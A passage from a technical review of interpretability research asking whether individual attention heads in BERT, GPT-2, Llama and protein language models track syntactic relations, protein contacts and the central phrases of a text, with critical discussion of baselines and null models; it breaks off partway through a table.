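In some clear cases, attention heads link different words than the annotation does. In "the cat's tail", the treebank that Clark and colleagues used links "tail" to "cat", while head 7-6 links it to the "'s". They counted the "'s" as correct, which gave the head 80.5% accuracy on possessives. Limisiewicz and colleagues found several more differences. Universal Dependencies (UD), the most widely used annotation scheme, makes "animal" the root of "the cat is an animal", whereas BERT's heads tend to treat "is" as the root. In "apples, oranges and pears", UD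 attaches "pears" to "apples", while the heads attach it to "oranges". When Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the annotation to match the heads more closely, the combined heads' accuracy on subjects rose from 70.1% to 76.0%, with no change to the model.

Six points is a sizeable gain, about half the lead that Clark and colleagues' best subject head had over its baseline. But it is hard to interpret, because Limisiewicz and colleagues chose their changes to the annotation after looking at the attention weights. A match between heads and annotation is much weaker evidence if researchers can adjust the annotation to fit the heads. They used the original annotation to compute their tree scores, where this problem mattered most.

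The best results hold under different annotation schemes. Clark and colleagues used Stanford Dependencies and Htut and colleagues used UD, but their scores are nearly the same for determiners (94.3% and 96.3%) and objects (86.8% and 86.4%). Prepositions are a harder test, because in "in the garden" Stanford makes "in" the parent of "garden" and UD does the reverse. Both studies found a head that links the two words, with accuracies of 76.3% and 88.8%. These heads apparently pick up a pairing of words that both schemes mark, but the results don't settle which word governs the other.

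Researchers can also probe for structures other than dependency links. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) starts from phases, the chunks in which sentences are built according to Minimalism, a theory that grew out of Noam Chomsky's work. It tests 13 recent models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. A head that seems to fit one theory poorly could fit another better, and researchers cannot test every theory.

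### Other languages

Because English word order is fairly rigid, a head that only tracks position can easily appear to follow grammar. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) builds trees from each head of multilingual BERT, a single model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and scores them on PUD in 18 languages. The baseline links every word to its neighbours.

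| Language | Adjacent words (UUAS) | Best head (UUAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 |
| German | 36 | 49 |
| English | 36 | 47 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 |
| Turkish | 52 | 55 |
| French | 40 | 41 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 |

The best head beat the baseline in every language, by 1 to 13 points. Head 8 in layer 10 was the best in seven of them, including Czech, Finnish and Russian, which is some evidence that it responds to a property these languages share. The one-point leads in French, Italian and Chinese mean little, since Ravishankar and colleagues picked the best of 144 heads on the same sentences they scored.

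The annotation scheme also matters. UD usually links content words to each other and attaches small words such as prepositions to them. Languages that use word endings instead have fewer small words between content words, so more of their links join neighbours. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that this explains the high baselines in Arabic, Korean and Turkish. A Korean score of 64 is therefore not better evidence of grammar than a Czech score of 53.

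Limisiewicz and colleagues got much worse results for two of the same languages. Their combined heads in multilingual BERT scored 28.8 on Korean, against 49.3 for a simple chain baseline, and 29.3 on Turkish, against 38.8. They chose the heads on other treebanks and required each link to have the right direction, and either difference could explain much of the disagreement. Given this evidence, it would be unwise to claim that single heads follow Korean or Turkish grammar. For English, German, French, Czech and Finnish, their trees beat the baseline by 6 to 16 points.

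### From BERT to current decoders

Nearly all of this evidence concerns BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and only 13% of the studies compare models that attend to the whole sentence with models that have a causal mask. Broad statements about large language models often rest on this older work. For example, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes heads for specific syntactic relations as amply shown in large language models, but four of the five studies it cites for this date from 2018 and 2019 and examine BERT-type models or translation systems.

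Specialists do exist in smaller decoders. Because of the causal mask, researchers can test only one direction for each pair of words, such as from a verb back to its subject. In GPT-2 small, four of the 144 heads pass the test that Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, take over from earlier work: a verb's largest weight must fall on its subject at least 10% more often than the most common position would predict. (Their own experiments ask whether these heads affect the model's predictions, with mixed results.)

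In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) followed such heads through training in their own small GPT-2 models and in Pythia, a family of decoders with publicly released copies from many stages of training. At each stage, they measured the share of links found by the best head for each relation. The share rose abruptly early in training, after roughly 64 million tokens in the GPT-2 models and 2 billion in Pythia, and the models' scores on a test of grammatical judgement improved afterwards. There would be no obvious reason for that improvement if the heads had learned a purely positional habit, although such a habit could also appear suddenly.

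For larger and newer models, the evidence comes from interventions on heads. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) replaces the output of one head at a time with its output on a different prompt, and measures how much this changes the sentence structure the model then produces. In Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, one head in each has up to about three to five times the average effect of the heads in its layer. In mGPT, an older multilingual decoder, the ratio stays below two and the effect seems to be spread over more heads. These results show that single heads can matter for syntax in fairly recent decoders, but not that their attention weights follow the links of a parse tree, because the method never compares the weights with one.

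So the older picture probably holds for decoders of GPT-2's generation. None of these studies reports accuracies by relation, with a fixed-offset baseline, for current Llama, Gemma or Qwen models. I would guess that these models also have specialized heads, given how early such heads appear in training.

### Links between clauses

Relations also hold between larger pieces of text. Rhetorical Structure Theory divides a document into clause-like units and arranges them in a tree that shows which units support or explain others. Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021), in *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, looked for such trees in models they had trained to summarise news. These models turn each unit into one vector, so their attention matrices have one row and one column for each unit.

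In one model with 48 heads, a single head did far better than the rest. On GUM, a collection of annotated documents from several genres, its trees had an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of 34.5. Averaging all eight heads of its layer gave 13.1, and random matrices gave 0.9. These comparisons omit the obvious positional rule of linking every unit to the one before it, which scores 41.7 on a later version of GUM. Only 40% of the head's links join neighbouring units, against 53% in the correct trees, so the head does not simply follow this rule. The figures that Xiao and colleagues report imply that it found about half of the correct links between neighbours and only about a sixth of the others.

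The score for the chain comes from *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Huber and Carenini, 2022). Huber and Carenini moved from summarisers to ordinary BERT and BART's encoder. Whole documents don't fit into these models, so the researchers slid a window along the text one token at a time and averaged the overlapping attention matrices.

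| Source of the tree | UAS, news articles | UAS, GUM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| Chain | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| Best BART head | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| Best BERT head | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| Parser trained on the same collection | 71.2 | 56.7 |

Huber and Carenini picked the best head on the test documents. They report that choosing it on separate documents lowers scores by about 1.6 points for BERT and 1.3 for BART. That would eliminate BART's lead over the chain and leave BERT ahead by two or three points. They also found that the heads' dependency trees resemble the chain more than they resemble anything else. Compared with the determiner and object heads, this is weak evidence of structure.

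### Contacts in proteins

Proteins offer a relation outside linguistics, the physical closeness of two amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it folds so that amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up next to each other. Protein language models are transformers that learn from these sequences as if they were text, without any information about the folded shape.

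*BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) examined five protein language models. It defined a contact as two amino acids within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the sequence. For each head, it calculated the share of attention weights above 0.3 that connected two amino acids in contact. This share was between 44.5% and 63.2% for the best head in each model, while only 1.3% of all amino acid pairs are contacts.

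The minimum separation means that a head gets no credit for attending to neighbouring positions, which is the main worry with grammar. A head might still score well through position alone, because contacts may be more common at some distances than at others. Vig and colleagues compared the heads with a null model that shuffled the weights in each row. Shuffling destroys any preference for a particular distance along with everything else, so this comparison can't show whether a head follows contacts or just favours certain distances. A fixed-offset baseline would have been a better test.

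*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) counts only contacts between amino acids at least 24 positions apart, where guessing pairs a fixed distance apart is unlikely to score well. Before scoring a head, Thorstenson averages the two directions of attention and subtracts the background level of each row and column, so that an amino acid that receives attention from all positions gains no advantage. For a protein of length *L*, the score is the share of the *L*/2 highest-ranked pairs that are real contacts. The best single head of ESM-2-650M, a widely used encoder-only model, scored 67.8% on a standard set of 200 proteins.

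On 29 proteins that were published after the model's training data and resemble nothing in it, the best head scored only 39.6%. The new proteins may be harder, but some of the drop probably comes from the model having memorised familiar sequences. The grammar studies lack a comparable check, even though part of PUD comes from Wikipedia, on which BERT trained. Still, 39.6% is a strong result for one head at such distances. Averaging the ten best heads, which Thorstenson chose using only ten labelled proteins, raises the score to 45.9%, so here too the information is spread over several heads.

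Vig and colleagues also tested properties of single amino acids rather than pairs, which a head can more easily match for the wrong reason. In one model, head 11-6 directs 49% of its strong attention to binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules, against a background rate of 4.8%. It directs 64% to positions that the cell chemically modifies after building the protein, which make up 0.8% of the sequence. But it also gives 83% of its attention to the amino acid cysteine, which makes up 1.3%. The head may simply attend to cysteine and match the other two properties because of where cysteine tends to occur.

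## Do some heads pick out the central phrases of a text?

Phrase centrality, like a binding site in a protein, is a property of one item rather than a relation between two, so a head can easily match it by attending to something else that correlates with it. It is also harder to define than a grammatical object. No treebank records it, so researchers use proxies: the score a graph algorithm gives a phrase, the keyphrases people assign to a document, or the words a model keeps when it summarises.

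### How MPRank scores a phrase

Boudin (2018) introduced MPRank, an algorithm that finds a document's keyphrases without training examples, in *Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction with Multipartite Graphs*. It first collects candidates, which are runs of adjacent nouns plus any adjectives directly before them. It then groups candidates that share word stems into topics, so "parse tree" and "tree" fall in the same topic.

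Each candidate becomes a node in a graph. Arrows run in both directions between candidates from different topics, but never between candidates from the same topic, so variants of one phrase can't recommend each other. (Graph theorists call such a graph multipartite.) The weight of an arrow depends on how close together the two candidates occur. If *P*(*i*) is the set of word positions at which candidate *i* occurs, the weight from *i* to *j* is

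$$w_{ij}=\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ \sum_{q\in P(j)}\frac{1}{|p-q|}$$

In an invented text, "attention heads" occurs at words 2 and 12, "parse tree" at word 6, and "tree" at word 10. The weight between "attention heads" and "parse tree" is 1/4 + 1/6 = 0.417, and the weight between "attention heads" and "tree" is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. There is no arrow between "parse tree" and "tree".

Boudin then adjusts the weights, because the variant of a phrase that best represents its topic tends to come early in the document. The adjustment strengthens the arrows into whichever candidate occurs first in its topic. If *j* is that candidate and *T*(*j*) is its topic, then

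$$w_{ij}\leftarrow w_{ij}+\alpha\, e^{1/p_i}\sum_{k\in T(j),\,k\neq j}w_{ki}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the position at which candidate *i* first occurs, and α, which Boudin tuned and set to 1.1, controls the strength. In effect, the earliest variant gets credit for the connections of the later ones. The exponential factor is 2.7 for the first word of a document but only 1.1 by the tenth, so it hardly matters after the opening words. A topic with a single candidate gets no boost, since the sum is then empty. In the example, the arrow from "attention heads" to "parse tree" gains 1.1 × *e*<sup>1/2</sup> × 0.625 = 1.13 and rises to 1.55.

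The last step is TextRank. Each candidate passes on its own score to the candidates it points to, in proportion to the weights of its arrows, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle:

$$S(i)=(1-\lambda)+\lambda\sum_{j}\frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,S(j)$$

The damping factor λ is 0.85. A candidate therefore scores high if it has strong arrows from other candidates that score high themselves.

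| Candidate | Score without the boost | Score with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| attention heads | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| tree | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| parse tree | 0.65 | 1.03 |

The boost reverses the order of the two variants, and it also improves accuracy on real documents. Boudin measured accuracy by F1@5, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the top five phrases that people also chose as keyphrases) and recall (the share of people's keyphrases that appear in the top five). On Inspec, a collection of scientific abstracts, F1@5 is 25.9% with the boost and 21.1% without it. Removing the boost lowers F1@5 from 12.2% to 8.8% on full-length papers, but only from 12.5% to 12.2% on news articles. MPRank's score therefore combines centrality in a graph with a deliberate boost for early phrases, and either could explain why a head agrees with it.

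### Heads that agree with MPRank

Wu and colleagues wanted to know why encoder-decoder models are good at generating keyphrases, and suspected that these models already judge centrality before anyone trains them for the task. They tested this on the titles and abstracts of 20,000 computer science papers, the test set of a collection called KP20k. For each head, they took the attention that each token receives, added it up over the tokens of a phrase, and multiplied the total by the number of tokens in the phrase:

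$$a_i=|n_i|\sum_{j\in n_i}\ \sum_{k=1}^{L}\alpha_{k\to j}$$

Here *n<sub>i</sub>* is the phrase, |*n<sub>i</sub>*| is its number of tokens, *L* is the length of the text and α<sub>k→j</sub> is the attention weight from token *k* to token *j*. A token receives a total attention of 1 on average, so a phrase made of average tokens scores 1 if it has one token, 4 if it has two and 9 if it has three, regardless of what the head has learned.

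They then correlated these values with the MPRank scores and reported the best head of each model. For BART and T5, they used the attention within the decoder and also looked for the head whose ranking found the largest number of human keyphrases. Heads and layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Best head against MPRank | Spearman's rho | Best head for keyphrases | F1@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
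| BERT-base | 3-0 | 0.300 | – | – |
| BERT-large | 0-5 | 0.351 | – | – |
| GPT-2 small | 0-11 | 0.626 | – | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 1-6 | 0.630 | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | 0-13 | 0.627 | – | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 0-6 | 0.626 | – | – |
| BART-base | 0-6 | 0.608 | 5-3 | 18.2 |
| BART-large | 0-9 | 0.585 | 11-9 | 19.1 |
| T5-small | 4-4 | 0.624 | 4-4 | 18.3 |
| T5-base | 8-4 | 0.621 | 8-1 | 16.4 |
| T5-large | 0-2 | 0.628 | 17-15 | 18.7 |
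| T5-3B | 0-8 | 0.648 | 21-27 | 18.3 |

The gap between BERT and the other models is large. Squaring rho gives the share of variance that two rankings have in common, which is about 40% for the GPT-2 heads and 9% to 12% for the BERT heads. Wu and colleagues concluded that autoregressive decoders, which produce text from left to right, contain heads that "approximately function as centrality assigners", while encoder-only models lack this information. "Lack" is a bit strong, since the correlation for BERT heads reaches 0.35.

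It is less clear that the heads *compute* centrality. GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and 1,200 heads to choose from instead of 144, yet the best scores of all four GPT-2 models are within 0.004 of each other. If models learned centrality, one would expect better models to learn it better. Only T5's best score rises with size, and nearly all of the rise comes from the largest model. The lack of variation suggests that the best scores depend largely on the texts and the scoring formula, perhaps together with the causal mask.

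In eight of the twelve models, the best head is in the first layer. A head there computes its queries and keys from each token's own vector and position, before any other head has brought in information from the rest of the text. In BART and T5, the decoder's first self-attention heads also come before the first cross-attention, so nothing from the encoder has reached them. The score between two tokens in such a head can therefore depend only on which tokens they are and on their positions. The head has no information about which candidates belong to the same topic or have well-connected neighbours, which is what distinguishes MPRank from a simple count.

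A more charitable reading is that these heads capture a crude form of centrality. Even in the first layer, the attention a token receives is summed over the whole text. If a head attends mostly to nearby nouns, a noun surrounded by many others will receive a lot of attention, and the total will roughly resemble the summed inverse distances in MPRank's graph. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that centrality may have more to do with low-level features, because the heads appear so early. But the claim that heads capture this kind of centrality is much weaker than the claim that the model has worked out what the paper is about.

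The results on human keyphrases don't fit the centrality reading very well either. Wu and colleagues write that the heads that track centrality are also good keyphrase extractors, and the best extractors do match MPRank's F1@5 of 18.8%. In five of the six models, however, the best extractor is a different head from the one that correlates best with MPRank. In four of the six, the best extractor is in the later layers, while the best correlating head is in the first layer. If agreeing with MPRank made a head good at finding keyphrases, the best extractor and the best correlating head should have been the same more often.

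These scores are also low in absolute terms. A KP20k paper has on average 3.3 keyphrases that occur in its title or abstract, so an F1@5 of 19% means that roughly 0.8 of the five proposed phrases are correct on average. Agreement with MPRank, a respectable algorithm by the standards of its field, does not show that a head identifies what people consider important.

### Heads that agree with people

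Kang and Shin compared heads directly with human keyphrases, without the graph algorithm. Their method, SAMRank, gives each token the sum of two scores. The first is the attention the token receives, *G*, which they set to zero for BERT's separator and GPT-2's first token because these receive so much attention that they would obscure the rest. The second, which they call the proportional score, should reward tokens that attend strongly to important tokens. To compute it, they multiply each column of the attention matrix *A* by the *G* of that column's token, divide the column by its new sum, and add up each row.

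The proportional score does not quite do this. López Z., Tang and Shimada (2024), in *Attention-Seeker*, noticed that the division undoes the multiplication:

$$\frac{A_{ij}\,G_j}{\sum_k A_{kj}\,G_j}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{kj}}$$

*G<sub>j</sub>* cancels, except where it is zero. The remaining score measures the share of other tokens' received attention that comes from token *i*, whether or not those tokens are important. Under a causal mask, this tends to favour late tokens, since few rows contribute to a late column. SAMRank still works slightly better with both scores than with either alone, but this must have a different explanation.

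SAMRank sums a phrase's score over its tokens and all its occurrences, but for single words it averages over occurrences. Kang and Shin ran it on each of the 144 heads in both BERT-base and GPT-2 small, using three collections, two of abstracts and one of full papers, and reported the head with the highest F1@15 on each collection. They numbered layers and heads from 1.

| Collection | BERT: best head | F1@15 (%) | GPT-2: best head | F1@15 (%) |
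|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspec (500 abstracts) | layer 3, head 11 | 39.73 | layer 11, head 1 | 39.72 |
| SemEval2017 (493 abstracts) | layer 5, head 2 | 37.53 | layer 11, head 1 | 38.78 |
| SemEval2010 (100 full papers) | layer 12, head 6 | 18.03 | layer 11, head 11 | 19.03 |

BERT and GPT-2 tie on Inspec, and GPT-2 leads by about one point on the other collections. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that encoder-only models don't carry information about key phrases. The two studies differ in almost every aspect of their methods. Wu and colleagues correlated whole rankings with scores from the MPRank algorithm and multiplied by phrase length, while Kang and Shin looked only at the top 15 phrases, used human keyphrases and removed the separator. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. BERT's heads didn't agree with MPRank under one particular formula, which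 doesn't show that they fail to single out important phrases.

The location of the best head is not stable either. In GPT-2 small, the head that agrees best with MPRank is in the first layer, and the head that agrees best with people is in the eleventh. In BERT, a different head does best on each collection. GPT-2 looks more consistent, because the same head does best on both collections of abstracts, and Kang and Shin report that two heads in its eleventh layer clearly stand out from the others. Those two heads are the best candidates in this literature for heads that specialize in picking out central phrases.

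Kang and Shin chose each head by its score on the same documents that they report, so the results are somewhat too high. This matters when the margins are small, as on Inspec, where SAMRank's best of 144 heads beats SIFRank, an earlier method based on word vectors, by 0.14 points. SIFRank's score did not benefit from a similar selection. Kang and Shin acknowledge that the best head depends on the type of text and even on the measure, since some heads do well on F1@5 and poorly on F1@15.

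Kang and Shin also tried three sizes of Llama 2, a family of decoders that Meta released in 2023. The largest has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. Its best head reaches an F1@15 of 39.76% on Inspec, 0.03 points above the best head of BERT-base. The gap is larger for the top five phrases, with an F1@5 of 35.06% against 33.96%. They see a clear trend towards better results in larger models, but a gain of about one point is weak evidence when there are over 30 times as many heads to pick from.

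### Using all the heads

Real applications usually have no human keyphrases to help choose a head. López Z. and colleagues designed Attention-Seeker to work without them. It computes a weight for every head from the text itself, instead of selecting one head.

For short documents, the method first marks the candidate phrases with a vector *H*, which holds 1 for each token inside a noun phrase and 0 for every other token. Multiplying a head's attention matrix by *H* gives the share of each token's attention that goes to candidates. The method sets this share to zero for tokens outside the candidates, then averages over all tokens to get the head's relevance. Next, it adds up the rows of all the attention matrices, weighting each row by its share and by its head's relevance. This gives every token a new score. In a second round, these scores replace the ones in *H*, which gives more weight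 to heads that attend to the candidates that scored high in the first round.

This procedure doesn't test whether a head recognises *key* phrases. The first round gives higher scores to heads that attend to noun phrases rather than to punctuation or separators, and the second gives higher scores to heads that agree with the majority. The procedure's strong performance is therefore interesting. The table gives F1@15 on Inspec, in per cent. The bottom row for BERT and GPT-2 repeats Kang and Shin's results, and the other figures come from López Z. and colleagues.

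| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all heads | 38.84 | 38.11 | 38.11 |
| Attention-Seeker | 40.15 | 38.89 | 39.22 |
| Best single head, chosen on the test documents | 39.73 | 39.72 | 40.21 |

The top row is the most informative. It uses the attention that each phrase receives, averaged without weighting over every head in the model, including those that attend to the previous token or to the separator. This average scores within one or two points of the best head found by searching the test documents. For BERT the difference is 0.9 points, and part of that comes from the proportional score, which the plain average leaves out. When Kang and Shin used only received attention for their chosen BERT head, it scored 38.36%, slightly below the result of averaging attention over all 144 heads. They had chosen that head for the combined score, so another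 head might do better on received attention alone. TextRank, which uses no language model, scores 36.65%.

On long documents, the plain average can even score higher than the best single head. For the full papers in SemEval2010, the best of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B has an F1@15 of 20.40%, compared with 22.07% for the plain average and 23.81% for Attention-Seeker. On Krapivin, another collection of full papers, the best head scores 0.8 points higher than the average. López Z. and colleagues suggest that different parts of a long document may have different best heads, which would put any single head at a disadvantage. They also warn that the single-head results may be too high, because with 1,024 heads to choose from, an irrelevant one can do well by chance.

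Mixing all the heads barely weakens the signal. If only a few heads had learned to recognise key phrases, mixing should weaken it badly, so most heads apparently carry some of whatever this method picks up. That fits a shared and fairly shallow cause better than it fits specialised heads, though it doesn't rule them out or identify the cause.

### Words that survive in summaries

As described earlier, Zhou and colleagues derived each word's importance from the model's own summaries, which has the advantage of relying on what the model keeps rather than on other people's judgement of what matters. They compared this importance with the attention each word receives while the model reads the prompt, in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

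Head 14 in layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B, the best of that model's heads, reached the nDCG@10 of 0.769 mentioned earlier on the 819 test dialogues of SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 short messenger-style conversations. On the same dialogues, 505 of the model's 512 heads reached at least 0.5. Agreement was weak on news articles. Larger models did no better than small ones, and Llama models did better than Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that certain heads capture a good part of what the model treats as important.

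Almost all heads of Llama-3.2-1B, including those in early layers, pass an nDCG@10 of 0.5, so passing it can't identify special heads. The threshold is also low. TextRank, which has no access to the model's internals, scores 0.536 on the same dialogues, where its rho is only 0.130. Zhou and colleagues also report that heads in early layers have a negligible rank correlation with importance. A head can evidently pass 0.5 even when its ranking of all the words has almost no correlation with their importance.

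Part of the reason is that the dialogues are short. They average 82 words by Zhou and colleagues' count, while the longest summaries have a target length of 100. A model that has to write a summary longer than the original will reuse most of it, and 78% of the words in the dialogues appear in at least one of Llama-3.2-1B's summaries. For news articles, which average 298 words, the figure is 47%. A head that ranks words at random has an expected nDCG@10 of roughly the average importance of all words divided by the average importance of the ten most important ones. This ratio is fairly high in a short dialogue where nearly all words have some importance, and much lower in a long article where half the words have none. Some of the gap between dialogues and news would therefore appear even if the heads behaved the same way on both. TextRank also scores lower on news.

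Zhou and colleagues could have settled how to interpret a score of 0.5 or 0.769 by scoring the attention heads of a network with random weights. They built such networks but used them only as a control for classifiers trained on hidden states. Those classifiers scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in nDCG@10 on the real models. The best reach about 0.8, so a classifier on a random network must reach something like 0.6 to 0.7, which again shows how high this measure can go without any learned knowledge of importance. For the attention heads, the appendix gives individual scores, averages by layer and 15 further measures for the best head, but no null model.

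The best head beats TextRank by a wide margin, 0.769 against 0.536, and with 819 dialogues the gap is not due to chance. Its top-ranked word is an important one 98.6% of the time. But these scores don't show what the head responds to. According to Zhou and colleagues, the most important words in the dialogues are mainly people's names, such as "Amanda" and "Eric", and in this kind of dialogue the speaker's name opens every message. A head that attends to names, or to the start of each line, would rank the right words at the top regardless of what the conversation is about. It would do much worse on news. It would also have a high nDCG@10 and a modest rank correlation, as head 14 does.

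The importance signal has a similar weakness. On a set of French call-centre dialogues, the highest scores go to words like "métro" and "remboursement" (refund), and also to "le", "un", "pour" and "de". It is hard to write a French summary without these last four, so their scores reflect the language more than the document. A head could match this part of the signal just by giving common words high weight. The rank correlations of about 0.4 that Zhou and colleagues find for some heads in middle and late layers are better evidence than the nDCG scores, because a random head would average zero, but they too could come from names and common words.

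### Centrality in the attention graph itself

An attention matrix is a weighted graph, as in the search for parse trees. The attention a token receives is its indegree centrality, the total weight of the arrows that point to it. So every head, even one with random weights, assigns centrality in this sense. Wu and colleagues tested whether centrality in the attention graph agrees with centrality in a separate graph built from the distances between phrases. Several other studies sound similar but use only the attention graph, and they do not claim that a head has learned to match anything outside the model.

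Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Guided Copy Mechanism for Abstractive Summarization*, computed the centrality of each source word from attention in the encoder's last layer, and trained a summariser's decoder to copy central words more often. On news articles, this raised ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with human summaries, from 41.71 to between 42.30 and 42.56. The score was almost the same whether they counted incoming attention, counted outgoing attention or ran TextRank on the attention graph for two or three rounds. Because they trained the model with this guidance, the result shows that attention can serve as a measure of importance, not that it already did so after pretraining.

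Lin and Ma (2021), in *Automatic Text Extractive Summarization Based on Graph and Pre-trained Language Model Attention*, gave each sentence its own BERT classification token and built a graph of sentences from the attention between those tokens. They then trained a second network on the graph to select the sentences for a summary. They report a ROUGE-1 of 29.85 on news articles, against 22.22 for taking the first three sentences. Xu and colleagues list 40.34 for the same rule on the same collection, so the comparison is hard to trust. On a second collection, taking the first three sentences scored higher than Lin and Ma's method.

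Counting incoming attention treats all sources alike, whereas PageRank, the algorithm behind TextRank, gives more weight to arrows from important nodes. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, relate the two using a walker that starts at a random token and moves between tokens with probabilities equal to the attention weights. After one step, the probability of being at a given token is its column sum divided by the number of tokens. After many steps, the probabilities settle at values that Erel and colleagues call TokenRank. In the unmasked matrix for "Cats chase grey mice", the probabilities are 0.18, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.32 after one step, and settle at 0.18, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.31. The ranking is the same here, but it can change when a token gets most of its attention from unimportant ones.

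Erel and colleagues worked with image models, where every part of the image can attend to every other. In a decoder, the causal mask means the walker can only stay in place or move to an earlier token, and the first token attends only to itself. The walker eventually reaches the first token and never leaves, so "Cats" ends up with a probability of 1 and the other words with 0. PageRank avoids this by letting the walker occasionally jump to a random node, and Erel and colleagues do the same for matrices that have no unique solution. The scores then depend on how often the walker jumps as well as on the head.

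Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, apply a version of PageRank to current decoders to find the tokens that later steps will need least and delete them from the KV cache. This cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which take up a lot of memory for long texts. In their version, the walker jumps mostly to recent tokens, and the final score also depends on the length of each token's value vector. They always keep the tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning.

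Their preliminary test, on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, includes the kind of comparisons that the keyphrase studies lack. They compared their PageRank scores with random scores, the recency of a token, its frequency in the text so far, and the attention it gets from the current token alone. PageRank best predicted which tokens would receive attention later, and deleting tokens by its ranking changed the model's output least. They didn't compare it with the plain column sum, so the test doesn't show that following attention over several steps works better than adding it up.

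The advantage over other deletion methods also varies between models. With 90% of the store deleted, the better of Kim and Park's two variants has the highest average over 16 long-text tasks for Llama-3.1-8B (36.9, against 35.8 for the best rival) and Qwen3-8B (39.1 against 37.2). For Gemma-3-12B, it scores lower than TOVA, which uses only current attention (37.6 against 38.4).

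## How much of a correlation comes from position, length and repetition?

A head's attention can correlate with a ranking of phrases even if the head has learned nothing about them. The attention a phrase receives depends partly on its position, its length in tokens and how often it occurs, and the ranking may depend on the same things. We can measure how much correlation arises this way with a null model, a head or network that has no information about the signal. The simplest null model is a head that attends equally to every token it can access.

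### A head that attends to everything equally

Without a causal mask, each of the *L* tokens in a text gives 1/*L* to every token, so every token receives a total of 1. Under a causal mask, the first token gives its whole unit to itself, the second gives 1/2 to each of the first two, and token *k* gives 1/*k* to each of the first *k*. Token *j* gets nothing from the tokens before it, so its total is

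$$\sum_{k=j}^{L}\frac{1}{k}$$

For a text of ten tokens, this gives:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With causal mask | 2.93 | 1.93 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Without mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a long text, the sum is close to ln(*L*/*j*). A token halfway through receives about 0.69, and only tokens in roughly the first 37% of the text receive more than the average of 1. In a 200-token abstract, the first token receives 5.88 and the last 0.005. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) derives a similar formula for a model in which tokens other than the first don't attend to themselves. Attention then favors early tokens slightly more, with the first of ten tokens receiving 3.83 and the last receiving nothing.

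We can use this to rank phrases with Wu and colleagues' formula, which adds up the attention a phrase's tokens receive and multiplies the total by the number of tokens. Suppose the ten-token text contains four phrases.

| Phrase | Tokens | Attention received, with mask | Score, with mask | Score, without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 4.86 | 9.72 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1 |
| C | 6–7 | 1.12 | 2.25 | 4 |
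| D | 9–10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 4 |

These numbers come from the two formulas, not from a model or a published study. With the mask, a head whose attention doesn't depend on the text scores phrase A almost 16 times as high as phrase D. Without the mask, its ranking of the phrases depends only on their length.

Scores under this formula grow with the square of a phrase's length. In a long text with a causal mask, a one-token phrase therefore has to be in about the first sixteenth of the text to outscore a two-token phrase in the middle. Boudin had already noted a related problem in keyphrase extraction, where methods that add up the scores of a phrase's words often propose several wrong phrases that share one important word. To limit this, he divided the scores of two rival methods by phrase length, whereas Wu and colleagues' formula multiplies by length.

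Tokens are often fragments of words, so a rare technical word can count as a long phrase. A word split into five tokens scores 25 in the unmasked null model, while a common one-token word scores 1. Authors often choose technical terms as keyphrases, so this bias could help a head find human keyphrases even if the head doesn't distinguish between words.

Repetition works the same way whenever the researcher adds up a phrase's occurrences, as Kang and Shin do for phrases of several words. When Wu and colleagues describe their formula, they don't say how they combine occurrences.

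### What MPRank has in common with this head

A bias in the head's scores produces a correlation only if the outside signal has a similar bias. MPRank favours repeated phrases, because it sums over all pairs of occurrences, and it boosts the earliest variant in each topic. Either bias could match one in the head's scores.

However, the rest of MPRank doesn't favour early phrases, as we can see by applying it to the ten-token text, using each phrase's first token as its position. The table shows MPRank's scores and their Spearman correlation with the causal null model in three versions of the text.

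| Version of the text | A | B | C | D | Rho with the null model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated phrases | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| D is a variant of A, in the same topic | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
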